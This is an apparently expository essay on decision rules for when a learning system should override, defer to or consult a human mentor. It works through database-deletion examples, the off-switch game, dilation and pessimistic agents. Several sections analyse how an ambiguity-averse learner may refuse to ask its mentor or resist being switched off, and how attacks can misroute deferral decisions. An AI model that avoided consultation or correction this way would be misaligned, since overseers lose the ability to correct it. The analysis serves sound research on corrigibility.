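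A shrinking ball makes sense when v is a frequency counted from many cases, because the sampling error of v is then smaller near 1 and the chi-squared ball has the right shape for that error. But a network's output is not a frequency, and its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs don't get smaller as it becomes more confident. For irreversible actions, a designer should use total variation or contamination, or cap the learner's reports before drawing any other ball. A cap of 0.99, for example, would stop the learner from ever deleting a database that has no backup.

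### Penalising distant distributions

A ball treats every distribution inside it as fully possible and ignores everything outside. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a softer rule, *multiplier preferences*, in 2001. All distributions count, but those far from the estimate carry a penalty. The value of an action is

min over p of (expected payoff under p + θ × Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from v),

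where a larger θ means more trust in v. As *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes, the rule approaches expected utility as θ grows without limit.

The minimum has a simple form, −θ ln(average of e^(−payoff/θ) under v). With payoffs counted relative to deferring, the learner overrides when this is positive, or

v e^(−G/θ) + (1 − v) e^(L/θ) < 1.

Rearranging gives the threshold

(e^(L/θ) − 1)/(e^(L/θ) − e^(−G/θ)).

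For L = 9, G = 1 and θ = 10, the threshold is 0.939, so a learner with confidence 0.93 keeps the database. With θ = 100, the threshold is 0.904, so the same learner deletes it.

At a report of 0.939, the minimising p is about 0.85. Overriding has an expected payoff of −0.51 at that p, and adding the 0.51 penalty for its distance from the report brings the total to zero. A learner slightly above the threshold therefore overrides even though it can identify a fairly close distribution under which overriding is a mistake.

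The rule's threshold also depends on the scale of the payoffs, whereas the threshold from a ball of fixed radius does not. Without a backup, L is 99 and the threshold for θ = 10 is 0.999995. For any single decision, some radius gives the same threshold as a given θ, but that radius varies with the decision. For example, θ = 10 corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.011 with a backup and 0.067 without one. This extra caution about large losses is useful, but it makes the threshold depend on the units in which payoffs are recorded. If someone records every payoff in tenths of a unit without rescaling θ, the threshold with a backup rises from 0.939 to 0.9999.

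A more basic objection is that the formula is identical to expected utility for someone who dislikes large losses. With θ = 10, the learner behaves as if deleting a useful database lost 14.6 units instead of 9, and keeping a useless one lost 0.95 instead of 1. Unless the designer sets a different θ for each kind of case, the learner treats well-supported and doubtful reports alike, just as it would if the designer raised L out of distrust in the network.

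Using several models doesn't automatically solve this. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) considers a decision-maker who doubts both the individual models and their weights, with a relative entropy penalty for each doubt. If both penalties use the same θ, the calculation depends only on the average prediction. Five networks that all predict 0.93 would then lead to the same decision as five whose predictions range from 0.88 to 0.98 with the same average.

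### Shifts in the inputs

The balls described so far vary the probability of mentor error in a single case without modeling why it might change. A designer who expects a particular kind of change, such as older databases or more finance departments, can instead build the set from the inputs.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least effort needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of sand, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it moves. With only two outcomes, it equals total variation multiplied by a constant. It becomes more informative when the designer can say how far apart two cases are. Suppose the probability that a database is useless changes by at most 0.01 for each month it has been idle, and the new company's databases differ from the recorded ones by at most two months in idle time on average. The average probability can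 then be at most 0.02 lower than the estimate from the reports, so the threshold becomes 0.92.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains that a Wasserstein ball of radius zero contains only the recorded data, while one as wide as the largest distance between two possible cases allows every case to be the worst one. The radius therefore sets how much the rule relies on the record. Unlike a Kullback-Leibler ball around the records, a Wasserstein ball can include cases nobody has seen, such as a tax database opened once a year. It protects against them only if the designer chooses a suitable distance measure. If distance is measured by months of idleness, a tax database idle for eleven months looks almost the same as an abandoned one, and the assumption that outcomes change gradually with distance fails where the learner needs it.

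With *group robustness*, the designer replaces the ball with a list of known groups and prepares for the worst of them, as Fröhlich and Williamson did with the US states. Suppose the learner reports 0.93 for cases from marketing, engineering and finance databases, where the mentor is wrong 96%, 94% and 85% of the time. In any mixture of the three, the mentor is wrong between 85% and 96% of the time. Under this rule, a learner that can't tell the databases apart should defer on all of them, while one that can should defer only on finance. The designer doesn't have to choose a radius, but the guarantee doesn't cover a fourth department or a change within one of the three.

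Small groups also make the rule too cautious. Suppose there are ten groups with 20 records each, and the true rate is 0.93 in all of them. The lowest observed rate will be 0.85 or less about 83% of the time by chance, so a designer who treats the observed rates as the true ones will usually forbid overriding needlessly. Merging groups avoids this but can hide a group whose true rate is low.

### Deferral systems under shift

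Several recent studies build robustness into the system that decides whether to act or pass a case on. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves that preparing for the worst distribution shift is equivalent to giving the system a bonus for abstaining. The system either picks one of two treatments, with outcomes between 0 and 1, or abstains, which is valued as a coin flip between them. The true outcome distribution may lie anywhere in a Wasserstein ball of radius α. The worst shift lowers the value of whichever treatment the system picks by α, but lowers the value of the coin flip by only α/2. The bonus is therefore α/2, and the system should commit only if one treatment looks better by more than α.

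In the running case with a backup, payoffs span nine units, so α = 0.05 corresponds to 0.45 units. The learner would override above 0.945, keep the database below 0.855, and flip a coin in between.

Sawarni and colleagues also have a version closer to the mentor case, in which a trusted baseline decides whenever the learned policy abstains. The combined policy goes into use only if separate test data show, with 95% confidence, that it is better than the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, it was worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, it improved on the baseline more often than three rival methods did, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show that the approval would still hold after a distribution shift.

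Optimizing over distributions doesn't always change the decision rule. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) look for the distribution near the data on which a model does best, rather than the usual worst case. They do the same for the expert, and defer to the expert when the expert's distribution fits the case better. With Kullback-Leibler penalties on the inputs alone, this is the standard rule of deferring when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a fixed amount. A second version, which also accounts for the outcomes on which the expert does well, was competitive with other methods and held up better on corrupted data.

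Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, tested attacks on a system that sends each input to a model or to one of several experts. The attacker makes small changes to the input so that the system sends it to the wrong model or expert. The experts' answers don't change, so all the damage comes from where the input is sent. The researchers trained the component that makes this choice against the worst small change to each input, and compared it with standard training.

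| Task | Standard, normal inputs | Standard, attacked | Robust, normal inputs | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (accuracy, %) | 72.8 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 49.8 |
| Object detection (precision score) | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |
| House prices (error, lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When the attacker steered images towards the weakest expert, accuracy was 13.4% with standard training and 64.8% with robust training. Robust training lost 5.8 points on normal images, so its average accuracy is higher only if the general attack affects more than about 15% of inputs. In object detection, the break-even point is about 2%. These experiments are strong evidence that a learner's choice between its own judgement and a mentor's can be the weakest part of a system, but weaker evidence about natural shifts, which aren't designed to fool the learner and can change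 inputs by far more than a small perturbation.

Natural shifts can also make a classifier worse at choosing when to abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure, including on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers became worse at picking the easy cases to answer. Raising the threshold then helps little, because the learner's reported confidence no longer ranks the cases correctly.

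A mentor's reliability can also change over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most deferral systems assume an expert is equally reliable at all times, although people get tired. Their system uses the expert's recent successes and failures to decide whether to defer. The mentor may also have known something that the records leave out. For example, a consultant who kept certain databases because of a phone call would look wrong if the records omitted the call. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) assumes a limit on how much such hidden information could have changed people's choices, and trains a deferral policy to be robust to the possibilities within that limit.

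### Choosing a radius without data from the new setting

No formula can produce the right radius from the old data alone, because those data contain no information about how far the new setting will differ. According to the theory summarized in *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under any shift requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or allowing the system to decline some cases.

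Li and colleagues bound the extra loss in the new setting by a sum of terms. As the radius of the ball grows, one term falls because the ball gets closer to the new distribution, and another rises because protecting against shifts that don't happen makes decisions worse. They see no principled way to balance the two if the designer knows nothing about the shift. If the designer knows how large the shift will be but not its direction, their results favour a ball of that size.

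If the designer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, their results can favour *robust satisficing*. The designer names an acceptable expected loss instead of a radius, and the method picks the action whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away from the estimate. In the running case with a backup, the loss from deferring rises more slowly, so the learner defers whenever the expected loss from deferring is acceptable. An acceptable loss of 0.95 gives a threshold of 0.95, the same as a total variation radius of 0.05. Without a backup, the two methods can lead to different decisions. At a report of 0.995, the expected loss is 0.995 from deferring, which is above the acceptable level, and 0.495 from deleting. The learner therefore deletes the database, although a radius of 0.05 would forbid it, so setting a low acceptable loss can lead to an irreversible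 action.

Hansen and Sargent choose the strength of the penalty by asking which models are hard to distinguish using the available sample. With 40 records, a model at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.02 from the estimate typically differs from it in likelihood by a factor of only about two, so the designer can't rule out either one. With 1,000 records, the factor is in the hundreds of millions. This method gives a reasonable minimum for the radius, but that minimum shrinks as the record grows and doesn't account for what happens after the record ends. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* cites Levin and Williams's 2003 objection that robustness around a single model can be partly illusory because the real uncertainty is much wider.

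Past shifts are a better guide if there are enough of them. A designer with records from 19 companies can measure how much the learner overstated its probabilities at each company when trained on the other 18, and use the largest overstatement as the radius. If the new company is as similar to the others as they are to one another, its overstatement has about a one in 20 chance of exceeding that radius. With only five companies, the chance would be one in six.

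The radius can be smaller than the largest possible shift, even when that limit is known. Suppose the designer is sure that the learner overstates its probabilities by somewhere between 0 and δ. A radius of δ covers every possible shift, but the midpoint rule uses δ/2, which halves the largest regret. For δ = 0.13 and t* = 0.9, the smaller radius gives a threshold of 0.965, while with the larger one the learner can never override. For a database with a backup, 0.965 is probably the better choice.

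A designer can also ask how large a shift would change the decision. Watson and Holmes recommend a similar check of an action's stability. For a report of 0.93 and a threshold of 0.9, overriding stops being worthwhile if the report is three percentage points too high, or if about one case in 31 comes from a source where the mentor is always right. People who know the company can judge whether errors of that size are plausible more easily than they can choose a Kullback-Leibler radius, which here would be 0.006. For a database without a backup and a report of 0.995, an overstatement of half a percentage point is enough to change the decision, and hardly any designer could rule that out.

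## Why an ambiguity-averse learner may refuse to consult its mentor

The thresholds so far apply once the learner has heard its mentor's advice, but a learner may also have to decide whether to ask. To *consult* the mentor is to ask for its opinion before choosing, without being bound by it. If asking takes no time or money, consulting is harmless for a learner that maximises expected utility, because it can ignore the answer. But a learner that follows the maxmin rule, which judges each option by its worst case, can end up worse off after asking, so it will sometimes prefer to act without hearing the mentor's opinion.

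### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility in prospect, meaning before anyone knows what the information will be. For each possible answer E, let EU(f | E) be the expected utility of option f after hearing E. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where each maximum is over the available options. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof as a comparison between an average of maximums and a maximum of averages. Someone who doesn't listen has to choose one option for every possible answer. Someone who listens can choose the best option for each answer, and can still choose the same one every time.

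For example, a learner is deciding whether to move a database to a cheaper server. It gains 1.5 units if the move is right, loses 1 if the move is wrong, and gets 0 if it leaves the database where it is. If the move is right with probability p, its expected payoff is 2.5p − 1, so the learner should go ahead when p is above 0.4. At p = 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.25.

Now suppose the learner can ask a mentor whether the move is right, and 90% of the mentor's answers are correct. If the mentor approves, p rises to 0.9 and the move is worth 1.25. If the mentor objects, p falls to 0.1 and the learner leaves the database alone. Each answer has probability one half, so consulting is worth 0.625, compared with 0.25 for acting without asking. Consulting adds nothing when the mentor is right half the time, but it becomes useful again when the mentor is right only 20% of the time, because the learner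 can do the opposite of what the mentor says.

The theorem assumes that the learner has a single probability for each event and maximises expected utility. The learner must also be certain that it will update by *conditionalisation* (replacing each event's probability with its probability given the answer) and then choose the best option. Finally, getting the information must change neither the options nor their payoffs. Even under these assumptions, a particular answer can be bad news, because the theorem concerns only the average over all the answers the learner might hear.

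### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the same reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* to argue that a robot can have an incentive to let people switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once goes beyond overriding because it includes disabling the off switch.

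The main result assumes that the human approves an action exactly when it benefits them. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the argument exactly analogous to the theorem about free information.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the game. An assistant program can book an expensive hotel for its owner at once or ask her first. It assigns equal probability to every value of the booking to her between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it asks, she approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at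 once because asking avoids the negative values, which have a probability of 0.4 and average −20.

The incentive to ask shrinks as the program becomes more confident. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is better by only half a unit, so a small flaw in the owner's answers could cancel the advantage.

Waiting in this game differs from consulting because the robot has to accept the human's decision. This has no effect when the human is always right, since the robot would want to follow every answer anyway, but it matters when the human can make mistakes.

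### When the learner does worse by asking

The learner is again deciding whether to move the database to a cheaper server. The move is still right with probability 0.5, but the learner now knows only that between 20% and 90% of its mentor's answers are correct.

If the mentor approves, the probability that the move is right equals the mentor's reliability, so both lie between 0.2 and 0.9. The expected payoff of moving is then between −0.5 and 1.25. If the mentor objects, the probability is between 0.1 and 0.8, and the expected payoff is between −0.75 and 1. Under the maxmin rule, the learner leaves the database alone in both cases, because the worst-case expected payoff of moving is negative and the payoff of leaving it is zero.

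Without an answer, the learner would have moved the database for an expected payoff of 0.25. It can work this out in advance, so it prefers not to hear the mentor and would accept a loss of up to 0.25 units to avoid doing so.

Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. The probability is exactly 0.5 before the mentor answers and a wide interval after either answer. Beforehand, the mentor's unknown reliability doesn't affect the probability. If the mentor is usually wrong, for example, approval is a bad sign and an objection is a good one, and the two average out to 0.5. Once the learner has heard one answer, there is no more averaging, so the probability depends on how reliable the mentor is. The learner can't infer that reliability from the answer, because approval has a probability of one half however reliable the mentor is.

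*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) repeats a simpler example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The two results might always match, or always differ. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is one half. After the first toss, whatever its result, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

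A learner with a single probability doesn't have this problem. If it considers every reliability between 0.2 and 0.9 equally likely, it acts as if the mentor were right 55% of the time. Moving is then worth 0.375 after approval and 0.125 after an objection, so the learner moves the database either way and loses nothing by asking.

The learner may refuse to consult even if it rules out a reliability as low as 0.2. Suppose it is sure that the mentor is right between 50% and 90% of the time. If it asks, it now moves the database only if the mentor approves. At a reliability of 0.5, this is worth 0.125, which is still less than the 0.25 from not asking. The learner consults only if it is sure that the mentor is right more than 60% of the time.

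The aversion has a limit that matters for dangerous actions. If the learner's choice without asking would be an option with a fixed payoff, such as leaving the database where it is, it can't lose by consulting, because after each answer it will choose either that option or one with a better worst case. So the maxmin rule creates a reason not to ask only when the learner is already prepared to act on its own judgement, which is when its owner would most want it to ask.

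### A plan the learner won't carry out

The learner could safely consult the mentor if it could keep to a plan. The table below shows the expected payoff of each possible plan at the lowest and highest reliability in the range.

| Plan | Mentor right 20% of the time | Mentor right 90% of the time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move whatever the mentor says | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move only if the mentor approves | −0.25 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
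| Move only if the mentor objects | 0.50 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan under the maxmin rule is to move the database whatever the mentor says. But after either answer, leaving it alone is best under the same rule. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Once an answer arrives, the learner no longer prefers the action it had planned for that answer, even though it knew in advance what both answers could be. Refusing to consult the mentor is one way to make sure it carries out the plan.

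Bradley and Steele show that the problem can arise even when nobody's reliability is in question. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, with ten marbles in each, and nobody knows how the colours are split. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. A bet that gains three units on black and loses one on white has an expected payoff of one unit, because the chance of black is one half. Once the bettor learns which urn will be used, the expected payoff can be anything from −1 to 3. A maxmin bettor would then decline the bet, and so would pay up to one unit not to be told which urn it is.

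### Is it irrational to avoid free information?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, treat such behaviour as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. They call a choice rational if the person who made it would not regret it after someone explained its consequences. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass this test in a single decision, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the choices fail it once information arrives between decisions.

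Their main example uses an urn with three colours. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) discusses a version with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays ten units on red or yellow is worth 6.67, because exactly two thirds of the balls win. The same bet on black or yellow could be worth as little as 3.33, so an ambiguity-averse person prefers red or yellow. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, the chance that it is black is at least one third, while the chance that it is red could be zero. They therefore switch to black or yellow, and would rather not have received the information.

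Keeping to the original plan avoids the switch but has another odd result. Suppose the person can buy the ten-unit prize for yellow as an extra before the draw. Without it, they prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, because they know the odds of black. With it, they prefer the bet that pays on red or yellow. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, the extra is worthless, and they face the same choice between black and red whether or not they bought it. Someone who keeps to their plan chooses red if they bought the extra and black if they didn't, so their choice depends on money they can't recover. Economists usually teach students to ignore such *sunk costs*.

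Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer another explanation for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiments. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them in their own favour, so suspicion is sensible. People may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. On this view, a designer shouldn't build the habit into a learner whose mentor has no reason to mislead it.

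Siniscalchi replies that the critics are expressing their own preferences about theories. In his analysis, no theory can allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people stick to their plans, and also make each choice depend only on what can still happen. Most replies to the critique drop one of these three requirements.

One reply is to commit in advance to consulting the mentor and moving the database whatever the answer, for a payoff of 0.25. This is easier for a machine than for a person, because a designer can fix the policy before the learner hears anything. But the learner must then act when the worst-case payoff of acting is −0.5 or −0.75. Its choice also depends on its history. A second learner that starts with an interval from 0.2 to 0.9 and no plan leaves the database alone. The two learners have the same options, payoffs and probabilities, so a supervisor who sees only the current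 situation can't predict which will act.

Another reply is to restrict the set of probabilities with *rectangularity*, a condition that Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed. It requires the set to include every combination of the probabilities that the learner might hold after each answer. In the server example, the learner would have to allow a probability of 0.2 after approval together with 0.1 after an objection, even though no single level of reliability produces that combination. Before asking, the probability that the move is right would then lie between 0.15 and 0.85 instead of exactly 0.5. The worst-case payoff of moving is −0.625, so the learner leaves the database alone from the start. It no longer has a reason to avoid its mentor, but only because it has already given up the 0.25 it could have expected from moving without asking.

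The set also has to match the information available to the learner. If no mentor were available, the learner would not have to widen its initial probability of 0.5, and it would move the database. With a rectangular set, having a mentor available can stop the learner from acting, even if it never consults the mentor.

Siniscalchi prefers to accept the inconsistency and let people plan around it. The learner predicts what it will do after each answer and uses that prediction to decide whether to ask. Its apparent dislike of information is then a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment. If the learner could bind itself to a plan, it would have no reason to refuse the answer. Without that ability, it may still refuse to ask, even when its owner wants it to.

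Commitment may not be the whole explanation, because people whose choices are dynamically consistent can still dislike partial information. Li (2015) studied such people, assuming they also care how information reaches them, and found that they dislike partial information exactly when their preferences have a property called *event complementarity*. This property is closely related to ambiguity aversion in several common models.

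### Permitting refusal without requiring it

Bradley and Steele see a conflict between three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having imprecise probabilities is rational, and every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes requires or permits paying to avoid free evidence. They resolve it by distinguishing rules that require such payments from rules that only permit them.

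Bradley and Steele favour a rule that permits any option unless another is better under every probability in the set. In the server example, the rule permits both moving and leaving the database after either answer, because each is better under some probabilities. The learner might ask, move the database and lose nothing, so the rule doesn't require it to avoid its mentor. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule never requires paying to avoid free evidence, and they report earlier work showing that no other rule for imprecise probabilities can do better in this respect.

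This answer is incomplete for a designer, because a machine has to choose one option even when several are permitted. Bewley's unanimity rule completes it with a default, which again determines the result. The midpoint rule, which minimises the largest regret, gives an answer without a default.

| Rule | After approval | After an objection | Willing to consult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, all reliabilities equally likely | Move | Move | Yes |
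| Maxmin | Leave | Leave | No |
| Unanimity, with leaving as the default | Leave | Leave | No |
| Unanimity, with moving as the default | Move | Move | Yes |
| Midpoint rule | Move | Move | Yes |

The midpoints of the two intervals are 0.55 and 0.45, both above the threshold of 0.4. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exclude Bewley's approach and minimax regret from their critique. Minimax regret does avoid the problem here, but Bewley's unanimity rule avoids it only with a suitable default. Most designers would consider it safe to leave the database alone by default, but that default gives the learner a reason not to ask.

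Under all of the rules, a learner willing to consult does the same thing whether the mentor approves or objects, so the answer is not useful here. To benefit from consulting, the learner needs to know more about how reliable the mentor is, for example from the results of repeated consultation.

### When the adversary chooses

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In both, an adversary picks the probability distribution from the set to maximize the learner's loss. The games differ only in when the adversary picks it.

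If the adversary must choose before the mentor answers, it must choose one reliability for both answers. The learner should then follow the plan with the best worst case, which is to move the database whatever the mentor says. If the adversary can wait for the answer, it can choose a reliability of 0.2 after approval and 0.9 after an objection. Moving the database then loses on average in both cases, so the learner should leave it alone. In each game, the learner's best strategy remains the best after it hears the answer.

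Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most decisions involve no such adversary, but the comparison helps a designer decide what the set of probabilities represents. A mentor's reliability usually depends on things that are fixed before they answer, such as how well they know the company's servers. That corresponds to the game in which the adversary chooses first, so the learner should keep to its plan and has no reason to avoid the mentor. The other game fits better if an attacker can read the mentor's answer and then interfere with the move. The answer then helps the attacker as well as the learner, so it makes sense for the learner to prefer that nobody hears it.

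They also prove that the best advance plan is to ignore the information if, for every probability the learner might assign to the outcome, the set includes a case in which the information is unrelated to that outcome. The range from 0.2 to 0.9 meets this condition because it includes a reliability of 0.5, at which the mentor's answers are no better than coin flips. A designer who has evidence that the mentor is not useless therefore has a reason to exclude useless mentors from the set, since the plan with the best worst case ignores the mentor's answers as long as the set includes one.

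If the set is rectangular, choosing by the worst case after each answer also gives a plan with the best worst case in advance. The timing of the adversary's choice then doesn't matter. But in the server example, making the set rectangular meant discarding the knowledge that made acting worthwhile, namely that the move is right with probability 0.5.

### Why the off-switch result is not a guarantee

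Neth uses these findings to argue that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee that an AI system will defer to people. The proof for the off-switch game requires a system that maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly. A designer may have good reasons to build a different kind of system, such as one that gives special attention to worst cases or uses imprecise probabilities. Such systems sometimes avoid information, so they may have no incentive to consult people.

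A reviewer of Neth's paper suggested that designers could avoid building such systems. Neth accepts that this is reasonable, but answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI systems to reflect that. Even a system designed to maximise expected utility might not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Exact conditionalisation can take an impractical amount of computation, so real systems will at best approximate it. If a system assigns any positive probability to updating incorrectly, it should refuse free information in some situations.

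Neth's other objection applies even when all of Good's assumptions hold. The owner's answer may be misleading, perhaps because the program misheard her or because she doesn't know what she wants. Take the hotel whose value lies between −10 and 90, and suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε whether or not she would like it. The expected value of asking and obeying is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

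Booking at once is worth 40, so asking and obeying is worse once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, it is worth 39.68.

Good's theorem still holds, because consulting is different from deferring. If the program could hear the owner's answer and then decide for itself, consulting would be worth 40 at an error rate of 2%, the same as booking at once. But the program would then book the hotel even if the owner refused, so she would not have the control that the off-switch game was meant to give her.

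The limit of 1.2% is so low because the program is already confident and a bad booking does little harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human mistakes. The value of asking and obeying is the expected benefit of good actions the human approves, minus the expected harm of bad actions the human approves by mistake.

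In the running case, suppose the learner can ask its mentor to check again before it deletes a backed-up database, and must obey the answer. The learner is 93% sure that the database is useless, and the mentor's second answer is wrong with probability ε. If keeping the database is worth 0, asking is worth 0.93(1 − ε) − 0.07 × 9 × ε, or 0.93 − 1.56ε. Deleting at once is worth 0.30, so the learner should ask if the mentor is wrong less than about 40% of the time. Without a backup, deleting at once is worth −6, so the alternative to asking is to keep the database. Acting on the mentor's permission is then better than keeping the database only if the error rate is below about 12%.

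Ambiguity makes the learner more likely to refuse to consult its mentor. If the learner knows only that the mentor's error rate is between 0 and 50%, asking about the database with a backup is worth between 0.15 and 0.93. A maxmin learner deletes the database without asking, because the worst-case value of asking, 0.15, is less than the 0.30 it gets from deleting, even though asking would be better at most of the error rates it considers possible.

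One response is that a system shouldn't always defer to people who make mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Neth agrees that ignoring the human can be rational if the system's initial beliefs are reasonable. But part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly, because the system would let people correct it. If people can send misleading signals, whether the system accepts correction depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, and those beliefs are probably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

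This is a strong objection to a claim of provable safety, but it is less informative about how often a system would refuse to defer, which Neth does not estimate. He argues that misleading signals are common enough that we should not assume refusals will be extremely rare, and that one refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. The database calculation partly supports him. Greater potential harm makes asking better than acting at once, but only if the learner recognises the harm, and an overconfident learner may not.

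### When the human can't rank the options

The off-switch game also assumes that the human can say which option is better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the human first tells the robot some of their preferences, and the robot uses these to estimate how much the human values a new option and the status quo. The robot then chooses the new option, keeps the status quo, or defers.

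In one version, the human can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than a certain amount. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, one for each option, both reduced by a small penalty for the human's indecision. If the robot knows the human's values exactly, it should never defer in such cases. For example, if the new option is worth 10, the status quo 9.5 and the penalty is 0.2, deferring gives 9.8 or 9.3, while acting gives 10.

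If the robot is uncertain about the values, the result depends on how it compares a set of payoffs with a single one. Benavoli and colleagues consider a strict criterion, under which deferring is optimal if its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as that of either alternative, and a lenient one, under which only its highest has to be. If deferring is worth 8 or 12 and the best alternative is worth 10, deferring is optimal under the lenient criterion but not the strict one. As with the maxmin rule, choosing the test that looks more cautious makes the robot less willing to leave the decision to a human.

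In another version, the human has several goals that can conflict, such as saving money and protecting customers' privacy. Each option then has a payoff for each goal, and one option is clearly better than another only if it does better on every goal. When one option is clearly better, Benavoli and colleagues get results much like those for a single goal. Otherwise the robot is undecided. They expect greater uncertainty about several goals to make the robot defer more often, but they don't prove this.

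In 1,000 simulations, robots learned a human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. Those that kept only a single best estimate of the human's values never deferred, while those that kept a probability distribution, even an approximate one, sometimes did. This shows that a robot needs some representation of its uncertainty in order to defer. Here the robot is uncertain about whether an action is good, which gives it a reason to ask the human. Dilation is caused by uncertainty about whether the human's answer is reliable, which can take that reason away.

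## Thresholds that change as the learner gathers evidence

In the rules described so far, the designer chooses the error band before the learner starts work. A learner that works with the same mentor for years can instead narrow its set of probabilities as evidence comes in, and then act alone more often. This is difficult when mistakes made while learning are irreversible, and when some choices produce no evidence.

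### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that either follows its own plan or lets a mentor choose the action. The agent makes this decision before it knows what the mentor would do.

The agent starts with a list of *world models*. Each model gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after any sequence of actions. The agent also gives each model a prior probability. At every step, it does the following:

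1. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation and reward, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It finds each plan's lowest expected reward among the models it has kept, and picks the plan for which this is highest. On a scale from 0 to 1, call that value Y.
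4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. It defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

In steps 2 and 3, the agent applies the maxmin rule to a credal set that it rebuilds after every observation. Suppose the agent is considering a database and has four models.

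| World model | Weight | Value of deleting | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the database | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A few people use it but have copies | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The yearly tax return depends on it | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Deleting it ends all future reward | 0.02 | 0 | 0.80 |

With β = 0.85, the agent includes only the top two models and plans to delete the database, because the worst value of deleting under those models is 0.84. With β = 0.95, it also includes the tax model, so the worst value of deleting falls to 0.20 and the agent plans to keep the database.

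Suppose the sampled mentor would archive the database, and the sampled world model values this at 0.95. The agent defers when Z is smaller than the difference between X and Y. At β = 0.85, that difference is 0.11 and the agent defers 5.5% of the time. At β = 0.95, the difference is 0.15 and it defers 7.5% of the time. Greater pessimism makes the agent defer more often because its own plan looks worse. The agent makes this comparison outside the worst-case rule, so it doesn't have the maxmin learner's reason to avoid its mentor.

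When the mentor acts, the agent updates its models of the mentor. For example, the mentor might keep 90% of idle databases under one model and 50% under another. If the two models start with equal weight, seeing the mentor keep one idle database changes their weights to 0.64 and 0.36. The agent also uses the result of the mentor's action to update its world models, just as it uses the results of its own actions.

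### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. As evidence accumulates, the models with the most weight come to predict correctly what will happen if the agent continues as it is, so the worst case among them is close to the actual value. If the mentor could still do noticeably better, X would often exceed Y, and the agent would keep deferring and learning.

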